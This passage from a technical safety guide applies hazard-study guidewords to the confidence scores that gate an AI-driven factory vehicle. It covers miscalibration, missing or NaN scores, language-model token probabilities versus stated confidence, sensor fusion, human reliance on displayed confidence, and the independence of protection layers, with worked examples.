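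The engineers should therefore test a new map before they install it, separately for each aisle and on outcomes they did not use to fit it. They should count both wrong goes and needless stops. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) found that repairing a language model's confidence scores could lower their prediction error without improving the decisions that depend on those scores. It treats adopting a repaired score as a separate step that needs its own evidence.

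### Adjusting the gate after every outcome

Adaptive conformal inference adjusts a threshold continually, not just after an alarm. It builds on conformal prediction, which turns a model's scores into sets of possible answers meant to contain the right one with a chosen frequency. At the gate, a set that contains only "clear" means go, and a set that contains both answers means stop. An error then means going when the right answer was not "clear".

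Let $\alpha$ be the share of errors the team will accept and $\alpha_t$ the share the gate currently aims for. The gate uses the lowest threshold at which wrong goes made up no more than $\alpha_t$ of the answers in the past record. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, update this value after each outcome:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

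Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is the step size. An error lowers $\alpha_t$, which raises the threshold. Suppose the team accepts the original rate of 230 wrong goes per 100,000 answers, so $\alpha = 0.0023$, and starts with $\alpha_t$ at the same value. Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005 in their experiments. After one wrong go,

$$\alpha_{t+1} = 0.0023 + 0.005 \times (0.0023 - 1) = -0.0027.$$

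A negative share of errors is impossible, so the vehicle stops for everything. Each answer without an error raises $\alpha_t$ by only 0.0000115, so it takes about 300 answers before even a score of 0.999 can pass again. The step size worked for Gibbs and Candès because they accepted a 10% error rate when predicting share-price volatility, but it is far too large for an error this rare.

A smaller step is gentler but slower. Gibbs and Candès prove that, after $T$ outcomes, the average error rate differs from the target by at most

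$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{T\gamma},$$

whatever happens to the data. With a step of 0.005, this limit falls to 0.0023 after about 87,000 outcomes. With a step of 0.0001, which would avoid the long standstill, it takes 4.3 million. The method also needs to know whether each go was wrong. The factory would reach 87,000 outcomes in nine days if it learned the result of every answer, but with about 200 audited outcomes a day it would take more than a year.

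Even then, the guarantee covers only the average over the whole stream. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this as weaker than the usual conformal guarantee. A run of wrong goes in one week can be balanced by a week in which the vehicle hardly moves. The update also leaves the scores uncorrected, as any change of threshold does. If the grey pallets had doubled the errors, the gate would have to stop at least 11,500 more times to return to 230 wrong goes per 100,000 answers. Factory staff would notice those stops long before anyone worked out the cause, so the gate should report every large change in its threshold to the engineers.

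## Missing, partial and mismatched scores (guidewords No, Part of, Other than)

For every "clear" answer, the gate needs the probability of the event in the design intent. Under the guideword No, the gate has no number to compare with its threshold. Under Part of, the number leaves out some sources of error, and under Other than, it is for a different event.

### Lost scores and invalid numbers

A score can go missing because a program crashes, a message is lost, or the calculation takes longer than the 0.5 seconds allowed. It can also arrive as something other than a number. Many programs return NaN, short for "not a number", when they divide zero by zero, and any test of whether NaN is above or below a threshold comes out false. A gate programmed to go if the score exceeds 0.980 will therefore stop on NaN, but one programmed to stop if the score is 0.980 or less will go. The two rules give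 the same result for every valid score, so testing with only valid scores won't reveal the difference.

### Scores that a provider withholds

Some systems take their confidence score from a language model's token probabilities, which the model assigns to each word or piece of a word as it writes. Companies that run models online can choose not to return these probabilities. In the forum post *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a user asks for another way to score confidence because the token probabilities are no longer available after their team switched to a newer OpenAI model. *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* reports a similar loss in Google's newer models, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned the probabilities. These are users' accounts, but they show how a routine upgrade can remove a safety-relevant input.

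The danger depends on how the absence shows up. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message stating that reasoning models don't support token probabilities. A developer would notice that error at once. In 2025, Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility (beta)* listed the request for token probabilities as "Ignored", and Anthropic warned that its interface silently ignores most unsupported fields. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user who wanted a confidence signal for classification labels reports getting an empty list. A program that calculates a score by multiplying the probabilities in a list would return 1 for an empty list, because the multiplication starts from 1. The gate would then receive a perfect score, as in the earlier example of the failed calibration map.

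### Missed objects have no score

The example vehicle's model classifies a whole stretch of floor, so it gives a score with "clear" even when it has missed a pallet. An object detector instead draws boxes around the objects it finds and gives each box a class and a score, as *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) describes. If it misses the pallet, there is no box and so no score. *TIDE* (2020), a toolbox for analysing detectors' mistakes, calculates how much better a detector would do if it found the objects it missed. Adding those detections would have meant giving each one a score, and none of the choices tested was satisfactory, so the toolbox removes the missed objects from the count instead.

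A detector gives no score to an object it misses, and the scores of the objects it does find are no substitute. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tested a detector that uses a laser scanner on 6,019 frames from road driving. In 15% of the frames, it missed at least one road user in a corridor ahead of the car. They found that a low maximum score in a frame identified these misses worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.436. They suggest that frames with misses tend to contain more objects, so at least one of them is likely to get a high score.

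The paper's own monitor uses the detector's internal signals over several frames and reaches an AUROC of 0.704. When set to catch 95% of the frames in which the detector misses an object, it also raises a false alarm on 76% of the other frames, so a factory vehicle that stopped at every alarm would hardly move.

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, compare a detector's internal features with those of a second, general-purpose vision model and reject pictures where the two disagree. They argue that a monitor given random input should output a warning, and they designed theirs so that two unrelated sets of features would almost never look similar enough to pass. On ordinary photographs, the detector found 64.3% of the people overall and 84.5% of those in the pictures that the monitor accepted. On six sets of unusual pictures, including cartoons and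 bad weather, it found an average of only 34.2% of the people in accepted pictures, so the monitor's design doesn't make an accepted picture safe.

### What the vehicle does without a score

The effect of a missing score depends on the gate's default. The table compares defaults for 100,000 "clear" answers, with costs rounded to the nearest hundred. The hardest 1,000 answers are those that should score 0.60.

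| Missing scores | Default | Wrong goes | Needless stops | Total cost, in needless stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 230 | 4,200 | 15,700 |
| 1,000 at random | Go | 238 | 4,158 | 16,100 |
| 1,000 at random | Stop | 228 | 5,148 | 16,500 |
| The hardest 1,000 | Go | 630 | 3,600 | 35,100 |
| The hardest 1,000 | Stop | 230 | 4,200 | 15,700 |
| All | Go | 1,030 | 0 | 51,500 |
| All | Stop | 0 | 98,970 | 99,000 |

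If scores go missing at random, the vehicle does slightly better by going than by stopping. Only 50 of the 1,000 answers would otherwise have led to a stop, and the stretch was blocked in eight of those cases. Without a score, the vehicle could rely on the overall share of right answers, 0.9897, which is above the threshold of 50/51. Stopping becomes the better default if more than one in 51 of the answers without a score is wrong, which is about twice the average error rate.

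Answers with missing scores could easily be that much harder than average. A cluttered picture may take longer to process and so exceed the time limit more often than a picture of an empty aisle. In *Missing logprobs in Chat Completions response*, a user whose token probabilities were sometimes absent asks whether the input text could be the cause. If the team doesn't know why scores go missing, stopping is the safer choice. Stopping is worse than going by the equivalent of about 500 needless stops if the losses are random, but going is worse by the equivalent of 19,400 if the losses fall on the hardest answers.

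When every score is missing, the table again favours going, but this would mean about 25 wrong goes per hour of driving. It would be better to take the vehicle out of service or have someone drive it by hand, but the cost formula leaves out both options.

Holding the last value is another common default. It can be sensible when the held value keeps the machine cautious. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped car. A tracker retains the stopped car until there have been nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses would lead to a crash. Holding "clear" has the opposite effect, because the vehicle keeps driving on increasingly old evidence. In the factory, the held score also comes from a different stretch. If neighbouring scores are unrelated, 95% of the held scores will pass the gate. With the hardest 1,000 scores missing,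 that gives 610 wrong goes, almost as many as defaulting to "go".

### Scores that cover only some sources of error

Part of applies when a score leaves out something that the intent requires. This can be a field such as the stretch number, but it can also be a source of error. Molloy and McDermid use a list of three sources that Kläs (2018), in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty*, explains in more detail:

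- Model fit: the model makes mistakes even with good data from the setting it was built for.
- Data quality: the input is worse than usual, for example because of dust on the lens.
- Scope compliance: the model may be in use outside its intended setting, such as German traffic-sign software on American roads.

A model's own score tends to miss the second source. Kläs gives the example of a low-resolution picture. Knowing the resolution doesn't help the model recognise an object, so training may lead the model to discard that information, although it would help estimate the chance of a mistake. The score can then be right on average but too high for poor pictures. Once the team knows that scores are too high for dusty pictures, the full row goes under More. The guideword Part of is useful earlier, before there are any outcomes to check, because it prompts the team to ask which sources the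 score covers.

Kläs and his colleagues at the Fraunhofer institute IESE developed uncertainty wrappers to estimate the sources of uncertainty separately. A wrapper treats the model as a black box and adds other measurements. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022) describe the steps in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*. Sensors or small models measure quality factors such as rain, darkness or a dirty lens. A decision tree then divides past cases into groups with similar error rates, using questions such as whether it was raining. Engineers count the model's mistakes in each group on new data and calculate an upper limit for the error rate at a chosen confidence level. A separate part of the wrapper checks the scope, for example by comparing the vehicle's location with a map.

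The upper limit makes the wrapper cautious when a group is small. For example, 200 answers without a mistake show with 99.9% confidence only that the error rate is below 3.4%. The vehicle's gate allows at most one wrong answer in 51, or 1.96%, so the vehicle would stop for this group. With no mistakes, the group would need 349 answers for the vehicle to proceed.

The scope estimate can matter just as much. Let $q$ be the probability that the vehicle is within its intended setting and $s$ the probability that its answer is right if so. Nothing is known about answers outside that setting, so the most that the engineers can claim is

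$$P(\text{right}) \ge q \times s.$$

With $s = 0.999$ and $q = 0.98$, the limit is 0.979, and the vehicle should stop despite having the highest possible score.

Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, tested a wrapper on series of ten traffic-sign pictures with simulated rain, dirt and other defects. A majority vote over the pictures so far reduced the error rate from 7.89% to 5.57%. Multiplying the error probabilities of the individual pictures made the combined estimate badly overconfident, because the same dirt or darkness caused mistakes in picture after picture. A wrapper that also used the level of agreement between successive answers had no measurable overconfidence. For 65.9% of cases, it could guarantee with 99.9% confidence that the error probability was at most 0.72%.

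The gains were less consistent in a medical test. In *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) applied wrappers to models that classify blood cells. Extra quality factors improved the estimates for some cell types, but not for two types that the models already classified well. Neither study included the part that checks scope, since all the data came from the intended setting, so the third source remains untested. The method's inventors ran both studies.

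A hazard study can also supply the factors. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance*, use a hazard analysis to find the environmental conditions that matter to an automated parking system. A single probability network combines these conditions with the uncertainty from the model and the data, and updates its estimate as the surroundings change.

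### Scores for a different event

The guideword "Other than" applies when a valid number is the probability of something else. One minus the score also fits this description, but its full row belongs under "Reverse". A subtler case is a detector's confidence in an object's class, which a program can mistake for confidence that the object exists. Suppose a detector gives a shape on the floor a probability of 0.30 each for pallet, crate and trolley, and 0.10 for empty floor. The probability that something is there is 0.90, but the highest class score is 0.30. A program that discards detections below 0.5 would delete the object and leave the path looking clear.

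In language models, the corresponding mistake is to treat a token probability as the probability that the answer is right. A token probability measures how likely the model was to write particular words. If a model is sure of a fact but could word it in four equally likely ways, each wording has a probability of only 0.25. The value also depends on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five open language models on four sets of questions and calculated the token probability of each answer after different prompts. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Since the answers were the same, the share that were right was also the same, so the two sets of values can't both be accurate probabilities of being right.

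Kim and Kang also compared these values with the confidence that the models stated in words.

| Score for the same answers | Mean ECE | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence ranked answers better than the first kind of token probability and worse than the second. In eight of the 20 combinations of model and question set, changing the prompt clearly reversed which score ranked answers better. The token probabilities had almost equal ECEs after the two prompts, but they were usually too low after the bare question and too high in all 20 combinations after the original prompt. Most of the change came from the instruction in the prompt, and even an instruction to give only a short answer had a large effect. This effect may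 explain why earlier comparisons of stated and computed confidence disagreed. An engineer who adopts a token score should therefore keep the prompt fixed as well.

Readers can mistake a stated percentage for a measured frequency. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that a language model learns how people talk about their confidence but not how accurate those people are. Developers can train a model to state accurate percentages. By the standard in *ConfTuner* (2025), a model should state 67% if its answer has a 0.667 chance of being right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that, without such training, models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. A score calculated from their token probabilities separated right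 from wrong answers substantially better.

Engineers can also calculate a score from the probabilities of the confidence values a model might state. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) takes the probability of each digit from 0 to 9 just before the model writes the first decimal of its confidence, then averages the midpoints of the digits' ranges, weighted by those probabilities. If a model has a 60% chance of writing 9 and a 40% chance of writing 5, it will most often state a confidence of 0.9 or higher, but the weighted average is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.55, or 0.79.

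None of these scores can replace another without a new calibration map. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated confidence is not, or the reverse. If a provider withdraws token probabilities and a developer applies the old map to stated percentages instead, the gate will keep receiving plausible numbers that nobody has checked against outcomes.

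### As well as and Intermittent

The guideword "As well as" covers a second number on the link, but it should also prompt the team to look for irrelevant influences on the score. Kim and Kang gave models ready-made answers and asked only for the probability that each answer was right. The stated confidence changed with the wording of a correct answer and hardly distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones. They also cite work in which a chat model was more confident in its own answer than in the same answer attributed to the user. A user's stated opinion might have a similar influence, which a team can test by asking each question with and without the opinion. For the vehicle, the team can photograph the same stretch with and without something harmless, such as a poster on the wall. If the poster raises the score, the full row goes under "More".

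Intermittent includes a score that repeatedly crosses the threshold. An uncertainty wrapper can cause this because its decision tree divides cases at exact values. In an example from Gerber and colleagues, moving a pedestrian from 14.9 to 15.1 metres away could change the estimate sharply. They tried smoother alternatives, which were slower and harder to interpret. The engineers can change the gate so that a stopped vehicle needs two passing scores in a row before it moves. In the earlier example of a blocked stretch that passes on 5% of pictures, this reduces the chance of a wrong go within ten pictures from about 40% to about 2%. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, but the traffic-sign tests suggest that the real benefit would be smaller.

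### Requirements for the interface

The link to the gate needs four additions to guard against these faults.

| Requirement | For the vehicle | Fault it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit "unavailable" value | A reserved code with a reason, never 0, 1 or an empty field | A program fills in a number when the score is missing |
| A named event | "No object taller than 5 cm in this stretch", with the version of the definition | The number belongs to another event |
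| A validity flag | On only if the checks of the lens, location and closed aisle all pass | The score covers model fit but not data quality or scope |
| A tested default | Stop and report the reason | The gate goes because nothing told it to stop |

A crashed program can't send "unavailable", so the gate must treat 0.5 seconds of silence as "unavailable". The name of the event matters even when the link carries only one score because, as Groß and colleagues note, nobody can interpret an uncertainty figure without knowing which failure it refers to. The gate should reject a score whose event or version doesn't match its own.

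The team should test the default by cutting the link, delaying scores and sending NaN while the vehicle is at full speed. It should repeat the test with the processor busy and every vehicle running, because a default that works for one lost score may fail when many are lost together. With 1% of scores missing at random, the vehicle stops for about 60 of every 1,000 "clear" answers instead of 50, still under the limit of 70. If a busy processor loses 10%, the vehicle stops for about 145, and the staff who release stopped vehicles may not keep up. The gate should also log the picture behind every missing score, so the team can check whether the losses are random or concentrated among the hardest answers.

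## Tracing each deviation to its consequences and recording it

An overconfident score can cause a collision in one system and make no difference in another, because each consumer uses the score differently. Besides the gate, the score may go to a sensor-fusion program, a person who weighs it against what they can see, or a router that sends hard cases to another model or to staff. The worksheet therefore needs a consequence for each consumer.

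| Guideword | Gate | Sensor fusion | Person who sees the score | Router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More | Wrong goes, if the score crosses the threshold | The camera outweighs a sensor that is right | Accepts more wrong answers | Hard cases stay with the first model |
| Less | Needless stops | The camera has too little influence | Rejects more right answers | Easy cases fill the queue |
| Reverse | Passes bad answers and stops good ones | The camera has most influence where it is wrong | Trusts the wrong answers and may be slow to notice | Easy cases go to staff and hard ones stay |
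| Late | The vehicle acts on the aisle as it used to be | The program combines different moments | Approves a stretch that has since changed | Help comes after the vehicle has had to act |
| No | The default decides | The other sensors decide, unless a program fills in a number | Has only their own judgement | The case goes nowhere without a default |

### An error that is harmless at the gate and dangerous in fusion

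Suppose the vehicle's model gives 0.999 to answers that should get 0.99. Both scores are above the gate's threshold of 0.980, so the vehicle makes the same decisions as it would with the correct scores. A team that studied only the gate could reasonably take no action on this fault.

Now suppose the factory adds a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, and a program that fuses its score with the camera's before the gate. If clear and blocked stretches are equally common and the two sensors make independent errors, the program can multiply the odds:

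$$\frac{P(\text{clear})}{P(\text{blocked})} = \frac{s_c}{1-s_c} \times \frac{1-s_l}{s_l}$$

If the lidar's score for "blocked" is 0.90, the lidar's odds that the stretch is clear are 1 to 9. When the camera gives "clear" the score it deserves, 0.99, its odds are 99 to 1. Multiplying the two gives odds of 11 to 1, a probability of 0.917 that the stretch is clear, and the vehicle stops. When the camera is overconfident and gives 0.999, the combined odds are 111 to 1, the probability is 0.991, and the vehicle goes, even though the stretch is actually blocked in one in twelve such cases.

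Raising a score from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the odds by about ten, so fusion needs much tighter limits on scores near 1 than the gate does. The vehicle's design intent allows answers scored 0.999 to be right only 99.8% of the time. If the lidar gives 0.95 for "blocked", a camera score of 0.999 leads to a fused probability of 0.981 and a go, while 0.998 leads to 0.963 and a stop. A camera score that meets its design intent can therefore still produce a go when the result should be a stop. A score of 1.0 is worse because its odds are infinite, so no other sensor can outweigh it.

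Underconfidence can have the opposite pattern. A score of 0.90 that should be 0.99 stops the vehicle when the gate reads it directly. But if the lidar also gives 0.90 for "clear", the fused score is 0.988 and the vehicle correctly goes.

Both assumptions behind the formula need checking. If 90% of stretches are clear and each sensor's score already takes this into account, multiplying the odds counts it twice. The program should then divide the result by 9, which turns 111 to 1 into about 12 to 1, a probability of 0.925, which leads to a stop. The sensors' errors may also not be independent, since the lidar may miss a clean pane of glass that the camera also misses.

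### What people do with a miscalibrated score

A person can correct for a bad score only after noticing it. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people which of three cities a photograph showed. Participants answered, saw an AI's suggestion with its confidence as a percentage, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for all participants, but its average displayed confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

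People followed wrong advice at a rate of 41% with the overconfident display and 28% with the calibrated one. They rejected right advice at a rate of 83% with the underconfident display and 73% with the calibrated one. The AI's help raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when its confidence was calibrated, 7.2 when it was too high and 6.5 when it was too low. Only 26% of people with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident one recognised the fault.

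A warning label is a weak safeguard to record in the safeguards column. In a second experiment, also with 126 people, participants were told whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and given feedback on their answers. About three quarters then recognised the fault, and people followed less of the overconfident AI's wrong advice. But they also trusted its answers less and rejected more of the right ones, so their final results were no better.

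Practice seems to help more. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge 50 times whether an AI was right, using only its stated confidence. Participants saw the correct answer after each judgement. The table compares the first and last ten judgements.

| The AI's confidence | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
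| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for scores that were too high or too low about as well as they learned to use the standard ones. Reversed scores were much harder to use, and 44% of people in that group never got reliably above chance, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. The researchers' learning model suggests that these people came to ignore the score without realizing it was reversed.

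Factory staff would learn far more slowly than this. The AI in the experiment was wrong half the time, so 50 judgements contained about 25 mistakes, and participants got immediate feedback on each. At the vehicle's gate, only about one "go" decision in 400 is wrong, and staff may never find out which. Staff who check stopped vehicles get more feedback, but only on the low scores.

Improving calibration may also have little effect by itself. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) showed probabilities of rain to 150 people and of loan repayment to 175 others. Calibration cut the ECE from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. It did not significantly change how much people said they trusted the model, and their decisions followed its predictions about as closely as before.

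What did change their decisions was a correction for the way people weigh probabilities. According to prospect theory, a theory of decisions under risk from behavioural economics, people treat a probability $p$ as though it were

$$w(p) = \frac{p^\gamma}{\bigl(p^\gamma + (1-p)^\gamma\bigr)^{1/\gamma}}.$$

Nizri and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.71$, a value from an international survey, which gives 0.99 the weight of 0.95 and 0.999 the weight of 0.99. When they applied an approximate inverse of the function to the calibrated scores, people's decisions followed the predictions significantly more closely. Following a prediction helps only when the prediction is reliable, so this result doesn't prove that the decisions were better. The participants also had little or nothing at stake.

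The correction would be hazardous if the display and the fusion program shared a link. By this formula, the display would have to show about 0.999 for a person to treat an answer as 99% certain. If the fusion program read the same number, it would override the lidar reading, just as the overconfident camera score did. The corrected number should go only to the display.

Scores can also affect people's judgment when the AI is absent, for example when a score is missing. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports that people's confidence in their own answers moves towards the AI's. This helps overconfident people if the AI is less confident than they are, but makes their overconfidence worse if the AI is more confident.

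In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that pictures of white blood cells showed a cancerous type. They practised with a model that was right 94% of the time, then worked without it. During practice, one group saw calibrated probabilities, another saw underconfident ones, and a third saw only the model's answers. Only the group shown underconfident probabilities became better calibrated, with its calibration error falling from 0.063 to 0.041 (zero is perfect). That group had learned to give less extreme estimates, but there was no clear sign that it had become better than the others at telling the cells apart. This supports using underconfident scores in training sessions, but gives no reason to send them to a gate.

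A team can measure how much staff at its own site rely on the AI. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) looks only at cases where a person's first decision differs from the AI's. Of these cases, over-reliance is the share of the AI's wrong answers that people switch to, and under-reliance is the share of its right answers that they don't switch to. To calculate either, the factory would have to record what staff decide before they see the score.

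### Routers and the order of the scores

Suppose the factory's staff can check 5,000 pictures out of every 100,000 "clear" answers, and a router sends them the 5,000 with the lowest scores. With calibrated scores, staff see 800 of the 1,030 wrong answers. If the answers that should score 0.90 scored 0.985 instead, they would still be among the lowest, so staff would see the same pictures and the overconfidence would be harmless. It would be dangerous with a gate, because a threshold of 0.980 would let those answers pass and raise the number of wrong goes from 230 to 630.

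The Reverse deviation is dangerous for both. When the score is inverted just in the loading aisle, staff see only 401 of the wrong answers. Sending the hard cases to another model instead of to staff helps only if that model doesn't miss the same grey sheets.

A router for a language model may have to rely on the model's stated confidence. This confidence often doesn't drop enough on hard questions, so some of them will score too high for the router to send them elsewhere. Michael and colleagues warn that users who can't tell when they need another source must either watch the model constantly or stop using it.

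Routers also need a way to wait. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for judging the actions that language models recommend in industrial plants. It accepts "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as valid actions when the evidence is poor or the model lacks the authority to act. An action that fails any hard check gets no overall score, so good results elsewhere cannot make up for the failure. The framework covers only two plant profiles so far, but the hard-check rule suits the vehicle well, since even a score of 0.999 should have no effect if the validity flag is off.

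### ECE does not rank the deviations by danger

The next table compares the deviations at the gate. The example for More is the map fitted on easy pictures, for Less the dusty lens, for Reverse the grey sheets, and for Late the grey pallets that made the map out of date.

| Per 100,000 "clear" answers | Wrong goes | Needless stops | Total cost, in needless stops | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As intended | 230 | 4,200 | 15,700 | 0 |
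| More | 630 | 600 | 32,100 | 0.36% |
| Less | 80 | 19,050 | 23,050 | 1.35% |
| Reverse | 629 | 4,599 | 36,049 | 0.80% |
| Late | 460 | 3,400 | 26,400 | 1.03% |

Among the four deviations, those with a higher ECE have fewer wrong goes. More has the lowest ECE and the most wrong goes, while Less has the highest ECE and fewer wrong goes than the intended scores. Ranking the deviations by total cost gives a third order. The exact reversal between ECE and wrong goes is a coincidence of the invented figures, but ECE can mislead for reasons that apply generally.

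ECE does not depend on the direction of an error. In both More and Less, the affected scores are wrong by 0.09, and ECE differs only because More affects 4,000 answers and Less affects 15,000. But More moves bad answers above the threshold, while Less moves good ones below it. ECE also counts errors that change no decision. The grey pallets cause 1,030 extra wrong answers, and 800 of them have scores at which the vehicle stops anyway.

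A team deciding which fault to repair first should therefore compare wrong goes and total cost, and consider how likely anyone is to notice each fault. Staff will soon complain about 20,000 stops, but Reverse and Late leave the number of stops unchanged. ECE cannot be calculated for missing scores, although losing the hardest 1,000 scores with a default of "go" caused 630 wrong goes.

### Testing whether safeguards are independent

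Several safeguards give much less protection than they appear to if one fault can defeat them all at once. Chambers works through an example for his factory vehicle using layer of protection analysis, which multiplies how often a dangerous event begins by the probability that each layer of protection fails when needed. In his example, a navigation error caused by drift would lead to a collision 0.1 times a year if nothing prevented it, and the vehicle has four layers of protection.

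| Layer | Probability of failure | Chambers's note on independence |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle's own anomaly detection | 0.1 | May fail with the main model if both learned from similar data |
| Remote override by an operator | 0.1 | Depends on the operator's fatigue and speed |
| A second collision-avoidance system, using lidar | 0.01 | A different sensor and algorithm make a shared failure less likely |
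| A hard-wired emergency stop button | 0.1 | Independent of the AI software |

Multiplying everything gives

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 = 10^{-6}$$

collisions a year, ten times better than the target of $10^{-5}$. The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose that the anomaly detection relies on the model's confidence score and the operator sees the same score on a screen.

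| What the overconfident score defeats | Collisions a year |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $10^{-6}$ |
| The anomaly detection | $10^{-5}$ |
| The anomaly detection and the remote override | $10^{-4}$ |
| Both of these and the emergency stop | $10^{-3}$ |

Losing the first layer uses up the whole margin. If the score also misleads the operator, the result is ten times worse than the target. The last row is possible because the operator has to press the emergency stop. Chambers notes that the button is independent of the software, but an operator who believes the aisle is clear may not press it. If the same person watches the screen and would press the button, the team should count the two as one layer.

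Chambers's second example, in which a person walks into the vehicle's path, is more robust. Its layers are anomaly detection, safety laser scanners, the lidar system and physical barriers, none of which relies on an operator. The result is $10^{-7}$ a year against a target of $10^{-6}$, and an overconfident score that defeats the anomaly detection only raises it to the target. However, the scanners and the lidar both use laser light. If a shared cause, such as thick dust, always disabled both together, the result would be $10^{-5}$.

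Layers also can't compensate for a model that is wrong very often. The invented vehicle makes almost six wrong goes per hour of driving, or about 11,600 in 2,000 hours. If each of these would cause a collision without protection, Chambers's four layers, even if fully independent, would reduce them to about 0.12 collisions a year, which is about 12,000 times his target.

### The completed worksheet

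Each row of the worksheet should end in a requirement that the vehicle can clearly pass or fail. The rows below cover the main guidewords at the gate, with counts per 100,000 "clear" answers.

| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Existing safeguard | Action and owner | Testable requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **More:** 4,000 answers that deserve 0.90 get 0.99 | Engineers fitted the map on easy pictures | 630 wrong goes instead of 230 | Staff audit 200 goes a day | Calibration engineer: refit the map on factory pictures | Of 1,000 random answers at 0.99, at most 18 are wrong |
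| **Less:** 15,000 answers that deserve 0.99 get 0.90 | Engineers fitted the map while dust covered the lens | 20,000 stops instead of 5,000, and staff may bypass the gate | Staff release stopped vehicles | Calibration engineer: refit the map with a clean lens | Any 1,000 "clear" answers cause at most 70 stops |
| **Reverse:** 400 wrong answers get 0.999 | The model treats a grey sheet as an empty floor | 629 wrong goes, with no change in the number of stops | The daily audit, which rarely samples this aisle | Vision engineer: fit a separate map for the loading aisle | In every aisle, at most 2 of 200 random answers at 0.999 are wrong |
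| **Late:** the score arrives 0.6 seconds after the picture | The processor is busy | The vehicle stops 0.2 metres inside a blocked stretch | The 2-second expiry, which is too long to help | Software engineer: brake unless a passing score arrives within 0.5 seconds | With delayed scores and a busy processor, the vehicle stops short of the stretch in 300 of 300 trials |
| **No:** the gate receives NaN and lets the vehicle go | The gate's rule stops the vehicle only for scores of 0.980 or less | 630 wrong goes if this affects the hardest 1,000 answers | None | Software engineer: stop for anything except a valid passing score | With the link cut or sending NaN at full speed, the vehicle stops short of the stretch in 300 of 300 trials |

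The limit of 18 wrong answers under More separates a calibrated map, which would exceed it less than 1% of the time, from the faulty one, which would stay within it roughly 2% of the time. The out-of-date map goes in a second row under More. For the last two rows, 300 trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the vehicle fails in fewer than 1% of such cases.

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives good examples of such requirements for a car that must recognise whether it is on a road where hands-off driving is allowed. If its confidence falls below 0.80, the car must request a safe state within 100 milliseconds. If a sensor sends nothing for 200 milliseconds, the car must change the weight it gives each sensor. If it has not updated its map for 24 hours, it may not drive fully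 autonomously until it gets an update or confirms the map another way.

These requirements cover low, missing and out-of-date information, but none of the nine in the paper's list requires the confidence score to be calibrated. A model that always gave 0.95 would never trigger the safe state, however often it was wrong. The list is meant as an incomplete illustration, and a guideword study would be a good way to find this gap.

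Requirements can also come from a target for the whole vehicle. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* uses hazard studies to identify the dangers. It divides the system's target among its parts using fault trees, which are diagrams of how smaller failures combine into a larger one. Suppose the factory's owner accepts one uncorrected wrong go in 100 hours of driving, and a second sensor independently catches 99% of wrong goes. The vehicle enters 240,000 stretches in that time, so the gate may make up to 100 wrong goes, or 0.042% of stretches. Even answers with a score of 0.999 are wrong 0.1% of the time. No threshold or calibration map could meet this target with the current model, so the row's action has to be a better model or a better second sensor.

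### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks for

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) is the main international specification for AI in cars. Its clause 13 covers safety analysis of the AI system, including analysis based on test results. The specification leaves hazard analysis of the whole vehicle to other standards. Its introduction describes the AI safety analysis as "focused on insufficiencies", which are limits on what a working system can do, such as a model's inability to recognise glass.

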